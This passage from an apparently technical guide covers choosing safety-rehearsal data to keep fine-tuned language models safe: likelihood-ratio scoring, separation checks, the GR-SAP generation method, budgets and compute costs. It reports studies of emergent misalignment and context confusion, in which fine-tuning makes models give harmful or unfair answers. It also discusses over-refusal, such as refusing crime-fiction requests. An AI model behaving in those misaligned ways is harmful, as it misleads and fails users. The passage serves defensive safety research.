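Scores from two fixed models can't reflect what the model forgets and relearns during training, as the RHO-LOSS example showed. The forgetting score has this problem even though it comes from a trial run, because adding rehearsal examples changes what the model forgets in the second run.

Updating the reference models during training can make the results worse. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried it with books as the target, continually training both models on the newly selected text. The target model became unstable early on, apparently because it was forgetting what it had learned from the small target set, and the final result was worse than random selection. RHO-LOSS avoids this problem by keeping the target model fixed while updating the background model.

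Even that compromise did not help in their benchmark experiment. RHO-LOSS with the better starting point averaged 48.5%, while CoLoR-Filter, which keeps both models fixed, averaged 49.1%. Staleness may matter more in rehearsal, which is meant to respond to forgetting. A cautious approach would keep the target model fixed and, if necessary, rescore the pool once or twice with a recent checkpoint as the background model.

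### A separation check before selection

Before scoring the full pool, a developer can catch many of these faults by testing whether the two models separate good responses from bad ones in a set that neither was trained on. This test needs only a few hundred labelled responses and no further training.

1. Set aside at least 100 responses from the target set before tuning the target model. Remove near-copies of them from the rest of the set, or memorisation will look like success.

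2. Collect three groups of contrasting responses. The first should answer the same harmful prompts unsafely, so that the topic alone can't give the answer away. The others should be helpful answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmless prompts. The refusals are important, because a target model that has trained only on refusals may make refusing more likely whatever the request.

3. Score everything exactly as in the real selection, including the treatment of length.

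4. For each contrasting group, calculate how often a good response outscores a bad one across all possible pairs. Statisticians call this the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for perfect separation.

5. Repeat the calculation for each kind of harm and for responses of similar length. Compare the results with those from length alone and from the target model alone. If either does as well as the ratio, the second model is adding nothing.

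Suppose four good responses score 1.5, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3, and five bad ones score 0.9, 0.2, 0, −0.4 and −1.0. The good response scores higher in 18 of the 20 good-bad pairs, so the AUC is 0.9. With 100 good and 100 bad responses, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to reveal a weak pair of models. Tuning a second target model on a different half of the target set and comparing the two rankings would also show how much the selection depends on which examples the developer had.

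Accuracy is a poor substitute for AUC. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes two classifiers for Arabic web text that had high accuracy on one test set but identified none of the high-quality documents. This can happen when good documents are rare, because a classifier can be right most of the time by rejecting everything.

The proportion of bad responses in the pool matters too. Suppose a cut-off keeps 90% of good responses and 10% of bad ones. If 50% of the pool is bad, 10% of the selected responses will be bad, but if 90% of the pool is bad, 50% of the selected responses will be. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the top-scoring responses from the real pool before using them.

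Good separation doesn't prove that the top-scoring examples are the best ones to rehearse. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) studied classifiers that filter pre-training text by its resemblance to a high-quality sample. Much of the improvement in benchmark results came from removing bad text, and the improvement was not due to the selected text being closer to the sample. A pair of models that passes the separation check may likewise help only by removing unsafe responses.

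Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, use a more demanding test. They ranked a pool by its distance from a sample of the target task, divided the ranking into ten bands and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each. When they measured distance with LESS, the loss on the target sample rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. With two measures that need less compute, the relationship was weak, and the farthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss. A low loss also did not guarantee good performance. In the nearest band, one of these two measures beat LESS on four of the five tasks despite a much higher loss.

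For rehearsal, three bands of the ranking would be enough for a first test. The developer would fine-tune three times on the same task data, each time adding the same number of safety examples from a different band (top, middle or bottom), and compare how the three models respond to new harmful and harmless requests. If the top band protects the model no better than the middle one, the ranking isn't worth using, even if its AUC is high.

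## Scoring the pool, setting the budget and counting the cost

Once two reference models pass the separation check, most of the remaining work is routine. Nobody seems to have published a run of the whole procedure on safety rehearsal, so the steps below are based on the most similar methods.

### The procedure

1. Assemble the pool and remove duplicates. Because the score ignores overlap, ten copies of a high-scoring refusal would take ten places in the budget. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend starting from a deduplicated corpus for this reason. For safety data, it is better to compare prompts than responses, because good refusals of very different requests can be almost identical. This is also the time to run a guard model, a classifier that labels replies as safe or unsafe, and to remove or rewrite the unsafe ones.

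2. Set aside the target set and the test sets before scoring anything. Split the data by prompt and keep paraphrases of a prompt together. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, used a pool of safe responses that shared no prompts with the task data or the tests, and kept another 1,024 safety prompts purely for diagnosis. Test prompts from a different source are stricter still.

3. Score every response under both models, using the same chat format and counting only the response tokens. Save the log-likelihood of each token. For 100,000 responses of 300 tokens, this takes about 240 megabytes, and the developer can then change the budget or the treatment of length without running the models again.

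4. Normalise for length. The score per token is the safer default for a mixed pool. Ranking total scores within bands of similar length is the alternative, but it needs plenty of candidates in each band.

5. Select by sorting or by weighted sampling. Sorting is simple and repeatable, and CoLoR-Filter uses it. Sampling lets in some lower-scoring examples, which is useful if the score may be missing something. Because raw likelihood ratios are so extreme, sampling needs a temperature T, with each example's weight set to exp(score / T). For per-token scores of 0.8 and 0.3 and a T of 0.5, the first response has about 2.7 times the weight of the second. Quotas for each kind of harm guarantee coverage, but they waste places if some kinds need more rehearsal than others. Li and colleagues saw a similar problem when they made TOSS mask the same share of tokens in every example. Safety was much worse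 than with a single ranking of all tokens, because harmful examples contain more tokens that need masking.

6. Mix the selected examples with the task data. Adding them keeps all the task data, while swapping them for task examples keeps the length of training fixed.

7. Fine-tune the aligned model on the mixture. As a control for the effect of cleaning, fine-tune a second copy with the same number of random examples from the same cleaned pool.

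### Where the candidates come from

The best candidates are probably the examples from the model's original safety training, if the developer has them. When Fang and colleagues rehearsed these examples in their OLMo2 runs, the share of harmful replies stayed the same as before fine-tuning.

Open safety datasets are free and large, but their labels need checking, either with a separate guard model or by having a person read a sample. Fang and colleagues removed every BeaverTails response labelled unsafe, yet the filtered dataset still made three of their four models more harmful.

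The remaining option is to have the aligned model write the examples. Averaged over responses y that the aligned model samples itself, the rehearsal loss is

E[−log p_new(y | x)] = KL(p_aligned ‖ p_new) + constant

where the KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model has moved from the aligned one on prompt x. Rehearsing the model's own answers therefore pulls harder as the model drifts. It also preserves the model's mistakes, since some of its own answers will be unsafe.

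### How GR-SAP generates rehearsal data

GR-SAP (Fang et al.) generates safety examples and corrects the unsafe ones. Its output could serve as a candidate pool for likelihood-ratio scoring, though GR-SAP doesn't use a likelihood ratio itself.

The method starts from a list of 38 kinds of harm, such as cybercrime, self-harm and privacy violation. For each kind, Fang and colleagues write a prompt telling the model that it has refused a specific request and asking it to repeat that request. They also write the first words of the model's reply, stopping where the request should begin, so the model continues by inventing one. They generate 512 requests for each kind of harm, or 19,456 in total, and then have the model answer them normally.

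Three filters clean up the requests. The first measures perplexity with a small Qwen model and drops the requests with the lowest and highest 5% of scores, which tend to be trivial or garbled. The second compares embeddings, numerical representations of meaning, and keeps only one of any two requests with a cosine similarity above 0.85. The third removes requests whose similarity to the kind of harm they should represent is below 0.5.

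WildGuard, a guard model, then checks the answers. If it flags one as unsafe, the aligned model gets the request again with a note that the request is harmful and should be refused. The new refusal replaces the unsafe answer, and the training example omits the note. Fang and colleagues call the requests that first got unsafe answers difficult cases and the rest easy cases. Typically, fewer than 10% of the answers are unsafe, so a random sample would contain few difficult cases. GR-SAP instead draws equal numbers of difficult and easy cases when it has enough of both.

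Safety examples make up 10% of the training set, or about 717 of 7,168 examples for the two mathematics tasks. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies, averaged over four safety benchmarks. Results after fine-tuning are also averaged over five tasks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Task data only | With Aegis | With GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama3 | 3.73 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 0.58 |
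| Qwen2.5 | 12.39 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 37.25 | 45.54 | 12.81 | 13.68 |

All four models ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning, so GR-SAP did more than preserve existing behaviour. In a test on Llama3, 5.91% of replies were harmful with the unfiltered examples, hardly better than the 6.28% with no safety data. The three filters made no real difference (5.99%). Removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%, which recovers about half of the damage from fine-tuning, and replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.58%. The replacement step also changed the mix, because half of the rehearsal examples could now be difficult cases, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from correcting the answers and how much from using so many of them.

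The result matters for likelihood-ratio selection because the aligned model seldom gave the corrected refusals, so a forgetting score would tend to rank them low. A developer could avoid this by reserving half the budget for difficult cases and ranking them separately from the rest.

GR-SAP has several weaknesses. It used WildGuard both to select answers for correction and to evaluate the final models, so any harm that WildGuard tends to miss would go undetected both times. The learning rate was at most 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the smaller rate that Zhang and colleagues tested, and higher rates usually do more damage. Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, fell from 82.35% to 73.09%, although accuracy varied widely between runs.

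Fang and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal, a serious omission for a method that trains the model on so many new refusals. One of their examples of an unsafe answer is Llama3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider that request reasonable, and a model trained to refuse it may refuse other fiction too.

### Setting the budget

Safety shares in the experiments described so far mostly lie between 1% and 10%, which is a sensible range to try first.

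Fang and colleagues tested shares from zero to 30% with OLMo2 and Llama3, and 10% generally worked best. When OLMo2 was trained on competition mathematics, raising the share from zero to 10% lowered its rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, from 3.02% to 1.38%. A 30% share made Llama3 less safe, and they suspect that larger shares bring in noise. Difficult cases may also have run short, since a 30% share needs about 1,075 of them.

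Chen and colleagues also found that a tenth worked best, but they meant a tenth of the safety pool. A smaller selection seemed to miss some conflicts between the task and safety, and using the whole pool gave worse results. Their method uses the selected examples to correct the direction of each training update, so the figure may not apply to plain mixing.

The share of safety examples can also overstate their weight in the loss if refusals are short and the software averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch. Suppose a tenth of the examples are 30-token refusals and the rest are 300-token task answers. The refusals then supply only 1.1% of the tokens, and the weight λ of the safety loss is about 0.011 instead of 0.11. Averaging within each example first would restore the intended weight.

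A small share also leaves many batches without safety examples. With 64 examples per batch and a 1% share, just over half of the batches will contain none. At 10%, almost every batch will contain some. A developer with only a few good examples can spread them evenly across batches or give them more weight in the loss. A 1% share with 11 times the usual weight has about the same λ as a 10% share, but the model may memorise those few examples.

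### What scoring costs

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) counted more exactly for three Llama 2 models and got figures 12% to 20% higher, so these estimates are close enough for planning.

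A pool of 100,000 candidates with 300 tokens each contains 30 million tokens. Scoring it with two 8-billion-parameter models takes

2 models × 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷) = 9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

Fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 examples of the same length for three epochs takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.8 × 10⁷) ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

So with large scorers, choosing the rehearsal data takes more compute than the whole fine-tuning run. The next table compares other arrangements. The reference models in the last two rows each train on 1,000 examples for two epochs.

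| Job | Operations | Share of the fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| Score 100,000 candidates, two 8-billion-parameter models | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ | 111% |
| Score 100,000 candidates, two 150-million-parameter models | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2% |
| Score 2,483 candidates, two 8-billion-parameter models | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 3% |
| Tune two 8-billion-parameter reference models | 5.8 × 10¹⁶ | 7% |
| Tune two 150-million-parameter reference models | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.1% |

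The simple rule somewhat underestimates the compute small models need. Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a 150-million-parameter model at about 5 × 10⁸ operations per token instead of 3 × 10⁸, which would raise the second row to about 3 × 10¹⁶, still under 4% of the fine-tuning run. With LoRA, the main run takes about a third less compute because training doesn't need gradients for the frozen weights, so selection takes more compute relative to the main run.

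These figures assume that a suitable small model already exists. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained their background model from scratch on 3.1 billion tokens, which takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than three times as many as the fine-tuning run. They could justify this because selection let them train the main model on far less data. In their books experiment, selection and training together took a fifth of the compute needed to reach the same loss with random data. Selecting rehearsal data can't save nearly as much, because the task data account for most of the training whichever safety examples the developer picks.

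The forgetting score is the version that takes the most compute, because it needs a trial fine-tuning run and two passes through the pool with full-sized models. For 100,000 candidates, it takes about 2.1 times as much compute as the main run. Finding difficult cases also takes extra compute, because the aligned model has to answer each prompt, but this can be manageable. GR-SAP's generation and cleaning took about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU.

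### Costs of other selectors

Yin and Rush compared data selection methods under a compute budget that included the selection. They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on general instructions and tested them on knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Selecting data from their pool took 10⁸ operations by word matching, 4.4 × 10¹⁶ by embeddings, 1.53 × 10¹⁸ by perplexity under a 7-billion-parameter model, and 8.27 × 10¹⁸ by gradients.

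Gradient-based selection generally gave the best results for a fixed amount of training data. But when selection counted towards the compute budget, word matching and embeddings worked better for models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The methods that need more compute were worth using only for the 70-billion-parameter model. From these results, Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model should be about five times as large as the scorer for perplexity selection and ten times as large for gradient selection. A likelihood ratio needs two scoring passes instead of one, so its threshold may be higher than five. An 8-billion-parameter model is about 53 times as large as a 150-million-parameter scorer, so it would meet even a much higher threshold.

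Chen and colleagues measured GPU time for several safety methods that filter the task data for Llama-3-8B. Selecting data with TOSS took 0.82 times as long as an ordinary fine-tuning run. SEAL, which uses bilevel optimisation (training a selector around repeated updates of the model), took 1.15 times as long. DualSelect, their own gradient-based method, took 0.44 times as long, and LARF, which compares internal representations, took 0.15 times as long. TOSS is the closest of these to likelihood-ratio selection, and it takes a lot of GPU time because it scores all the task data with two models as large as the one it protects.

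Bilevel selection of safety examples is also slow. *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu et al., 2025) took 3.87 hours to choose 5,000 of 11,604 examples for a model's initial safety training. Training took 3.01 hours on all the examples and 1.29 hours on the selection. The selection therefore saves 1.72 hours per run and starts to save time overall on the third run.

### When a selection can be reused

A score from a target model and a fixed background model doesn't depend on the task data, so the developer can score the pool once and use the ranking for every fine-tuning job on the same aligned model. If the target set changes, only the target model has to score the pool again. A new version of the aligned model may have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to repeat the separation check.

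The forgetting score has to be recalculated for each new task, and probably for a large change in learning rate, because both affect what the model forgets. Chen and colleagues found signs that the best safety examples vary with the task data. Their method chose examples by loss and by how strongly their gradients conflicted with the task. On average, the sets it chose for two different batches of task data shared only 19% of their combined examples. They limited the extra compute by choosing new examples once per epoch. More frequent updates raised total compute from 1.34 to 1.82 times that of an ordinary run without improving safety.

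Even repeated use may not justify the most compute-intensive methods. Yin and Rush found that gradient-based selection with a 7-billion-parameter model had to be used for about ten tasks to match the best alternatives for the same compute, and for about 20 to beat them.

### When more random examples are cheaper

Training on one more rehearsal example for three epochs takes about 4.5 times as much compute as scoring one candidate with two 8-billion-parameter models. Scoring 100,000 candidates with those models therefore takes as much compute as rehearsing about 22,000 extra random examples, which is more than the entire task dataset. With 150-million-parameter scorers, it takes only as much as rehearsing about 420. If the budget is 1,000 examples, selection with small scorers is worth its compute only if the chosen 1,000 protect the model better than about 1,420 random ones.

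Scoring part of a large pool is often a good compromise. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best 1,000 of 2,483 candidates average about 1.0 standard deviation above the pool's mean, the best 1,000 of 10,000 about 1.8, and the best 1,000 of 100,000 about 2.7. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 candidates takes ten times as much scoring to raise that average by about 50%, and a higher score doesn't guarantee better protection.

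Adding random examples is the cheaper choice for a single fine-tuning job with a clean pool and no suitable small scorers, provided that the extra examples improve safety without causing too much over-refusal. A pool of 2,483 examples is small enough to rehearse in full, which would lengthen the example run by about 12%. But if the pool contains many unsafe replies, adding more random examples can make the model worse, so the developer should clean the pool before increasing the budget.

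## What the score over-selects and what it misses

A rehearsal set made up entirely of high-scoring, well-written responses can still protect a model badly. The likelihood ratio inflates the scores of some kinds of example for reasons unrelated to their usefulness, and it does not measure what the set lacks.

### Stock refusals

If most responses in the target set begin "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the target model learns this phrase before almost anything else. The phrase then raises the score of every response that contains it, and it raises the per-token score most when the response contains little else.

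This problem arose in the published experiment closest to likelihood-ratio rehearsal. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) wanted to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They adapted Moore and Lewis's method to rank examples from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and mixed the top-ranked ones into the task data. Unlike in safety rehearsal, the pool contained only harmless requests, and the tests measured bad behaviour on general questions rather than compliance with harmful requests.

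Their score compares the aligned model's loss per response token, L_A, with the average loss L_M of several deliberately misaligned models:

s = (L_M − L_A) / (L_A + ε)

None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test. Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, and rehearsing them led to more incoherent answers to general questions. Since the pool was meant to contain only harmless requests, some of these refusals were probably mistakes. Kaczér and colleagues therefore removed responses whose first ten words included terms such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot". The table gives the share of misaligned answers from two Qwen2.5 models, averaged over four harmful fine-tuning sets, when the added examples equal 5% of the task data.

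| Examples mixed in | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30.3% |
| Random | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| Highest-scoring | 2.3% | 11.3% |
| Highest-scoring, refusals removed | 1.0% | 4.5% |

In the larger model, the unfiltered ranking did worse than random selection on three of the four datasets. Even with the filter, the ranking beat random selection on only two of them, and each result comes from a single run. When the added examples equalled 50% of the task data, the unfiltered ranking beat random selection in the larger model (0.5% against 1.0%), perhaps because a larger selection also includes examples ranked below the refusals at the top.

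A developer can detect this bias by comparing how often responses share the same first five words in the selected data and in the pool. Over-refusal is a later symptom, and *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes it as a risk of too much safety replay. Refusals are the behaviour to preserve, so removing them all would defeat the purpose, but the developer can limit each stock opening to, say, 5% of the budget. Training the background model on a random sample of the safety pool should also help, because both models will then predict the stock phrases well and the effect will largely cancel.

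### Near-duplicates

Near-copies of an example enter the selection together. A safety pool can contain hundreds of them if someone has put different harmful requests into one jailbreak template. In theory, the importance weight corrects for this, because its denominator is the text's probability in the pool, which rises with every copy. But a background model trained on a small sample learns little about how often each text recurs.

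Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas (2024), in *TSDS*, describe the same problem in a method that selects the candidates nearest to each target example. If 100 of those neighbours are copies of one text, its content gets 100 times the probability of any other. Their remedy is to divide each candidate's probability by the local density

ρ = Σ max(1 − d²/h², 0)

where the sum runs over the whole pool, d is the distance between two examples and h sets how close counts as similar. A text with no close neighbours has a density of 1. Adding two exact copies raises this to 3, so each copy then counts as a third of an example. Performance stayed steady when they duplicated 1% of the pool up to 1,000 times.

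The same correction works for likelihood-ratio sampling. A developer who sorts prompts by the ratio instead of sampling can work down the ranking and skip any prompt too similar to one already chosen. If selected prompts are much closer to their nearest selected neighbours than prompts in a random sample of the same size are to theirs, that suggests the selection contains too many similar prompts.

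### Harm categories common in the target set

A target model improves most on the kinds of request it trains on most. If a developer's 500 trusted refusals mainly concern cybercrime and violence, candidates in those categories will tend to score higher. This is appropriate if the target set reflects the behaviour that needs protecting, but often it will only reflect which examples were easiest to collect. Sorting by score makes the imbalance worse, because a modest difference in the categories' average scores becomes a large difference in their shares of the top-ranked candidates.

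Suppose a pool has ten harm categories with 200 examples each. Scores in each category follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 and an average of 1.0 for cybercrime, 0.9 for violence and 0.4 for each of the other eight. To compare selections, suppose also that rehearsing n examples from a category reduces the safety damage there to 5/(5 + n) of its original size and has no effect on other categories.

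| | Top 100 by score | Top ten in each category |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime examples | 56 | 10 |
| Violence examples | 36 | 10 |
| Examples from each other category | 1 | 10 |
| Average score | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| Damage remaining, averaged over categories | 69% | 33% |

The quotas lower the average score by about a sixth but leave less than half as much damage as selecting by score alone. This advantage depends on protection not spreading between categories. If every example protected all ten categories equally, both selections would leave about 5% of the damage. Quotas can also bring in bad examples when a category has few good ones, so it is better to leave a quota unfilled than to lower the standard.

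A more flexible remedy is to subtract each category's average score and divide by its standard deviation before ranking. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar adjustment on influence scores from LESS, the gradient-based method. LESS most often selected examples that scored well for a general-knowledge test, but a model trained on the tenth of the pool it selected did slightly worse on that test than one trained on random data (64.7 against 64.9).

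The BIDS method standardises the scores for each target example. It then adds one candidate at a time, choosing the one whose influence on some target example most exceeds the current selection's average influence on that example. Llama-3-8B averaged 46.0 across seven tests with BIDS, 44.9 with random selection and 44.4 with LESS. The tests covered skills such as coding and mathematics, so the results show only that balancing can help when one part of the target dominates the scores.

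### Surface format

If the trusted refusals end with bulleted safety advice and the background data are plain prose, the target model will predict bullet points better than the background model does. Bullets will then raise a reply's score whether or not the reply is safe.

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) searched Alpaca for harmless examples that resemble harmful ones and found that lists, bullet points and mathematics were common among the closest matches. The method compared gradients and internal representations, not likelihoods. Format was partly informative, since fine-tuning on 100 random lists or 100 random mathematics examples damaged safety more than fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples. The lists chosen by the method did still more damage. Although format helps to identify damaging task data, it may be useless for choosing protective refusals.

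Selecting directly for a surface feature can make a model much less safe. When Zhang and colleagues rehearsed the safety examples with the longest responses, attacks on Llama3 succeeded 50.2% of the time, much more often than after fine-tuning on the task data alone.

A simple way to check how much format affects the score is to rewrite a few dozen responses in another format, without changing their content, and score them again. If the scores change by as much as the usual gap between safe and unsafe responses, format has too much influence. The best remedy is to match the formats of the target and background training sets, so that neither model is better at predicting bullet points or headings.

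### A few extreme weights

An overfitted target model can give one example a far greater weight than the rest, which matters much less for sorting than for weighted sampling. An effective sample size far below the number of candidates is a sign of this problem. If 999 candidates have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is only about 4. Capping weights at 10 raises it to about 926, but the weighted data then no longer matches the target distribution exactly.

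Dividing by a loss, as Kaczér and colleagues do, can also produce extreme scores. Suppose a short answer has a loss of 0.02 under the aligned model and 0.10 under the misaligned models, while a longer answer has losses of 1.0 and 2.0. Without ε, the scores are 4 and 1, so the short answer ranks first even though its losses differ by only 0.08. Adding an ε of 0.1 to the denominator changes the scores to 0.67 and 0.91, which puts the longer answer first. The plain likelihood ratio doesn't need this correction because it doesn't divide by either model's loss.

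Another remedy is to estimate weights for groups of examples. *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (2024) sorts texts into clusters by meaning. Every text in a cluster gets the same weight, which is the cluster's share of the target set divided by its share of the pool. One unusual text can't change that weight much. But safe and unsafe replies to similar requests may fall in the same cluster, so a developer would still need another score to choose between them.

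### Axelrod's criticisms and cynical selection

All these remedies adjust a score that rates each example separately. Axelrod argues that cross-entropy difference has deeper faults. It gives no useful ranking when the target and pool are alike. It also doesn't ensure that the selection covers the target, because the target model can assign a high probability to every selected sentence even when whole parts of the target vocabulary are missing from the selection. Finally, the ranking doesn't determine how many sentences to keep, so users have to try several cut-offs, train a system on each selection and compare the results.

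His alternative, *cynical selection*, scores each sentence by how much it would improve the selection made so far. It uses the simplest possible language model, one that predicts each word from its frequency in the selected text. The loss of this model on the target text is

H = −Σ P(v) log [C(v) / W]

where P(v) is the share of word v in the target text, C(v) is its count in the selection and W is the selection's total word count. A candidate with w words, in which v occurs c(v) times, changes the loss by

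ΔH = log [(W + w) / W] + Σ P(v) log [C(v) / (C(v) + c(v))]

The first term is a penalty that grows with the candidate's length. The second is the gain, which is zero or negative, and is largest for words that are common in the target but rare in the selection. The procedure is as follows:

1. Count the words in the target text and in any examples already chosen. Words not yet selected need a small starting count, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.
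2. Calculate ΔH for the candidates.
3. Add the candidate with the lowest ΔH and update the counts.
4. Repeat until ΔH becomes positive and stays positive, which means that further additions would make the fit worse.

Calculating ΔH for every candidate at every step would take too long, so Axelrod's version first finds the word with the largest estimated gain and then considers only sentences that contain it. It also replaces words that are not distinctive of the target with a few labels, which leaves about 10,000 words to track.

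In an invented example, "malware" and "overdose" each make up 4% of the words in a target set of safety prompts. The 1,000 words selected so far include "malware" 50 times and "overdose" once. Each new candidate has ten words, nine of which never occur in the target set.

| Next candidate | Penalty | Gain | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another "malware" prompt | 0.0100 | −0.0008 | 0.0092 |
| First additional "overdose" prompt | 0.0100 | −0.0277 | −0.0178 |
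| Second | 0.0099 | −0.0162 | −0.0064 |
| Third | 0.0098 | −0.0115 | −0.0018 |
| Fourth | 0.0097 | −0.0089 | 0.0007 |

Cynical selection therefore adds three "overdose" prompts and stops, whereas the likelihood ratio gives a "malware" prompt the same score no matter how many have already been selected.

Santamaría and Axelrod ran the first published test of cynical selection, choosing from 17.6 million German–English sentence pairs to match TED talks. With two million German sentences, a language model trained on the cynical selection had a perplexity of 192.5 on the talks, compared with 289.2 for Moore and Lewis's method. With one million, the cynical selection left 85% fewer target words uncovered. Translation improved much less. In systems that also used the in-domain data, the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.50 to 27.85 at two million sentences and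 from 28.07 to 28.60 at six million. In the more realistic systems with an extra language model, the difference at six million was only 0.08. With safety data too, better word coverage may improve the model's behaviour less than it improves perplexity and coverage statistics.

The method doesn't remove every bias. *Automatic Document Selection for Efficient Encoder Pretraining* (2022), which extends it to whole documents, notes that it tends to select short sentences, although Santamaría and Axelrod found that the selected sentences were about as long as those in the talks. In its faster batch mode, the method can also select hundreds of copies of a phrase like "Thank you." In their test, selection took a day and 60 gigabytes of memory, but a safety pool of 100,000 examples would need far less.

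Like DSIR, cynical selection relies on word counts, which are a poor guide to whether a response is safe. For rehearsal, it would therefore make sense to remove weak responses with the likelihood ratio and then apply cynical selection to the remaining prompts. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on safety data.

### Domain classifiers and overfitting to the target set

A classifier trained to tell target examples from pool examples scores resemblance more directly. Iter and Grangier (2021), in *On the Complementarity of Data Selection and Fine Tuning for Domain Adaptation*, compared this approach with the likelihood ratio, which they call contrastive data selection. They trained a model on general data, then on a selected part of it, and then on the target set. The translation target was 6,000 pairs of news sentences, and the language-modelling target was 5,000 Yelp sentences.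 The table gives results after all three stages. Higher BLEU and lower log-perplexity are better.

| Selection method | English–German, BLEU | English–Russian, BLEU | Yelp, log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 26.89 | 24.92 | 4.145 |
| Likelihood ratio | 27.27 | 25.08 | 4.151 |
| Logistic regression on word pieces | 27.54 | 25.35 | 4.108 |
| Fine-tuned BERT classifier | 27.78 | 25.52 | 4.069 |

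BERT is a pretrained language model often used for classification, and knowledge from its pretraining may explain part of its lead. But logistic regression, a very simple classifier, also beat the likelihood ratio in all three columns. On the Yelp data, selecting by likelihood ratio gave a slightly worse final result than not selecting.

Poor separation explains only some of this. In English–German translation, the likelihood ratio distinguished target examples from general ones with 67% accuracy, compared with 94% for BERT, but in language modelling its accuracy was 92%, slightly better than a small neural classifier's 89%. Iter and Grangier also point out that the selected data can be too similar to the target set. After training on about a million selected sentence pairs, the translation model did better on the target training examples than on new examples from the same domain, although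 it had not yet trained on either. The selection had transferred quirks of the small target set to the model, and training on the target set itself then added little.

Later work suggests that classifiers are not the best choice either. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2024) grouped web text into up to millions of clusters and sampled from each according to how often it occurred in the target set. This consistently beat a classifier on three language-modelling domains and on multiple-choice questions, but the paper didn't compare it with the likelihood ratio.

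These methods may rank differently for safety rehearsal. News and restaurant reviews differ from general text in vocabulary, whereas a safe reply and an unsafe one can share a topic and most of their words. A suitable classifier would therefore have to take the request and response together as input, as guard models do. The translation pool also contained many mismatched sentence pairs, so a good classifier had more to remove than it would in a clean safety pool. Finally, all these experiments taught a model a new domain, whereas an aligned model can already refuse unsafe requests.

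The overfitting result is more likely to carry over, because it comes from estimating a score with a small target set. Developers who plan to rehearse their trusted examples anyway gain little from adding near-copies of them. They can check for overfitting by keeping some trusted examples out of the target set and comparing the fine-tuned model's loss on these with its loss on the target set. A large gap suggests that the selection is too narrow. Fewer tuning steps, a larger target set or a limit on similarity to the target examples should broaden the selection.

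### The cost of narrow coverage

Safety training covers more than refusing obviously harmful requests, and a rehearsal set can leave some of what it teaches unprotected. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 appropriate answers about one subject, then tested the models on a related subject where the same behaviour would be wrong. The table gives the range of misaligned answers across the four models.

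| Fine-tuning subject | Test subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of app users | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Animals or soldiers taking physical risks | Physical safety of people | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Scores on broader alignment tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Bakman and colleagues attribute the effect to similar internal representations of the two subjects, which cause training on one to change how the model handles the other.

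They then tried to protect the privacy behaviour with general safety data. They added 500 to 4,000 examples labelled safe from a dataset covering 19 harm categories and, separately, the 2,483 examples introduced by Bianchi and colleagues. Neither reliably reduced misalignment, even when the safety data were four times the size of the fine-tuning set, but about 50 good answers to privacy questions returned misalignment to its original level.

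The experiment may exaggerate the effect because a language model wrote the training and test questions to resemble each other, and the 50 protective examples came from the same collection as the test questions. But ordinary data can cause the problem too. Bakman and colleagues found 391 examples in Dolly that involve choosing between harmless options, such as vehicles that might get a flat tyre. Models trained on these gave more unfair answers about groups of people, such as job applicants, than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

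The general safety data in this study were not chosen by likelihood ratio, so a better selection might have helped. However, with a target set of ordinary refusals, the score would probably not rank careful advice about user data highly. A forgetting score is more promising, because a trial run on the research-data examples should make good privacy answers less probable, but it can select such answers only if the pool contains them.

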